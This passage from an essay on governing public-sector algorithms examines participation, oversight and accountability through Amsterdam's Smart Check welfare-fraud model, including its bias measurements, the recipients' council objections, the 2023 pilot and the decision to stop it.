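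Dykstra's argument is conceptual and comes from software security, so it is not evidence that directors who keep such records give better answers. But if it is right, accountability requires less understanding than many people assume. The remaining tension between understandability and accountability would then come mostly from the work of maintaining both a full record for the forum and a short card for the public.

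### What participation adds and complicates

Researchers have done fewer experiments on participation than on the other three. Participation depends on understandability, because people can't comment usefully on a system they don't understand. It can also improve understandability by revealing what confuses readers. But it matters who takes part. Daish and colleagues developed their bias chart with people from engineering disciplines, who weren't much like the eventual users. People who had never seen such charts struggled with one of its three main features. The team made a short video to help, but users still rated the version with charts as the hardest to use.

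There is no comparable evidence for participation and oversight. Faas and colleagues' workshops did not measure whether the redesigned screens helped graders catch errors, and the people who acted as applicants for the Joint Research Centre did not help design the checks. Applicants might well improve oversight by pointing out which files deserve a second look, such as those with late payslips, but they might also ask for so many checks that investigators rush all of them. Neither study can show which effect is stronger.

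Participation and accountability can conflict. If a tenants' council approves the limit on fruitless investigations and the limit turns out to be too high, the director can say that the tenants agreed to it. Yet participants without formal power depend on accountability, because an organisation can ignore their advice unless it has to explain itself to someone else. The evidence on how participation and accountability affect each other comes from individual cases, and the most detailed is a welfare system in Amsterdam.

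### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes *Smart Check*, a model the city of Amsterdam began designing in 2019 to decide which applications for social assistance to investigate. Caseworkers normally read each application and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could request bank records or visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would flag fewer people and be right more often, sparing up to 125 people from debt collection and saving €2.4 million a year.

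The city knew how badly such projects could go. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities, with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

Amsterdam chose an interpretable model called an explainable boosting machine. It calculates a separate contribution for each characteristic and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender or nationality. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an application with a score above 0.56 was sent for investigation.

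The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. An interpretable model makes it easy to see that a second address raises a score, but it doesn't show whether past investigators were right to be suspicious of second addresses, or whether the model wrongly flags one group more than another.

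For that, the city needed bias tests, and it first had to decide what to count. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
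| Share of flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the fourth, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. When the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making an imperfect model fairer by one of these measures will generally make it less fair by another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That choice was defensible, but it was based on values, and data scientists have no special authority to make it.

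In 2022, the city tested the model on recent applications and had staff re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers. They were biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

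To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases where non-Western applicants had made real errors counted for less, and cases where they had made none counted for more. The team did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between these groups nearly disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction widened that gap. The city had not looked at parents in its bias analysis.

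### The recipients' objections

In late 2021, the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the presentation covered the model's purpose, data and bias analysis in depth, and was followed by questions and time to deliberate. Presenting the project understandably was an important challenge for the team, according to the same account.

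In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It objected that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of fraud was discriminatory. It considered processing so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also worried that the city's algorithms lacked transparency and democratic control.

The city acted on part of this advice by reducing the number of variables and removing age, but it kept developing the model. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the reporters there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to support Smart Check.

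The members seem to have understood the proposal well enough, since they identified specific variables that could discriminate and the team agreed with them. But no change to the variables could answer their main objection, that the city should not profile applicants at all to find such a small share of fraud. Better explanations made their participation more useful to the city but did not make them more willing to accept the system.

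The city council, which could hold the executive to account, learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. By then the city had been working on it for years. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party council member, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it. This may be a common pattern. *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good work*, a study of council meetings in a large Dutch city from 2016 to 2023, found that members rarely discussed data-driven welfare technology.

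### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, one employee would check that a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff received training and instructions meant to prevent automation bias.

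The results were disappointing, although accounts of them differ. According to the Pulitzer Center feature, the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. It now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the opposite of the original pattern. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, however, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive.

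The journalists' account deserves more weight on performance, because they published an analysis based on counts the city produced for them. But the comparison with caseworkers is weak, because descriptions of the pilot conflict. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced manual screening during the pilot, while the feature describes a person reviewing the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody could directly compare the two methods on the same people.

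The city may be right to call the pilot's results on bias "inconclusive". Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a rate about 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated both sexes equally, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The real numbers may give a clearer result, but 1,600 applications are not many for detecting a difference of this size.

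The model probably flagged more applications simply because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for real applicants, among whom suspicious cases were much less common than in the training data. The city could have raised the threshold. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to improve the model.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city could not be sure the model did not discriminate, and he later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing. Earlier that month, Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had advised the city on the project, had recommended stopping the pilot. The city council agreed with the decision in April 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

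Certainty was a very demanding standard. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, algorithmic fairness researcher Hilde Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible, and that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The city had not decided in advance how much certainty would be enough. After the pilot, in October 2023, the city's executive replied to the local audit office in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*. It promised to discuss with the council how to exclude bias as far as possible and what trade-offs this involves, and said that high-risk algorithms would in future go to the executive itself for approval.

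### Two readings of Smart Check

One can read this story as a failure of the requirements. The city built an interpretable model, tested it for bias, consulted recipients, trained its staff and published an entry in a register, but the system was still not good enough to keep. The people most affected had told the city to stop 20 months earlier. Interpretability did not prevent the bias, and three stages of human checking did not spare applicants from extra investigations. The public documents were also misleading. The Algorithm Register entry, last updated in September 2025, listed the system as out of use but still stated that the model could identify suspicious applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally.

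The same facts also support the opposite reading. A method for managing risk has to be able to lead to a decision not to use a system, and this one did. Tests revealed the first bias before it could affect anyone, the pilot limited the harm from the second, and an identifiable politician stopped the system because he expected to have to defend it. The city gave reporters several versions of the model, which let them check the city's claims. It also discovered that its caseworkers were biased, which it might never have measured otherwise.

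The second reading is more convincing for the model, and the first for the recipients. The tests, the pilot and the alderman's accountability worked together to determine whether Smart Check was good enough, but none of them gave recipients a real say in whether the city should attempt it. Their advice changed the list of variables, but the project was stopped only once somebody with formal power shared their concern about discrimination. If the city council had voted earlier, with the recipients' advice in front of it, that advice might have had some force. An earlier vote would have delayed the project by a few months at most and would not have made the model harder to understand or oversee.

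When the city stopped the model, caseworkers also went back to screening applicants, a process that the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The Participation Council could no longer press for it because the city had discontinued the council in 2024.
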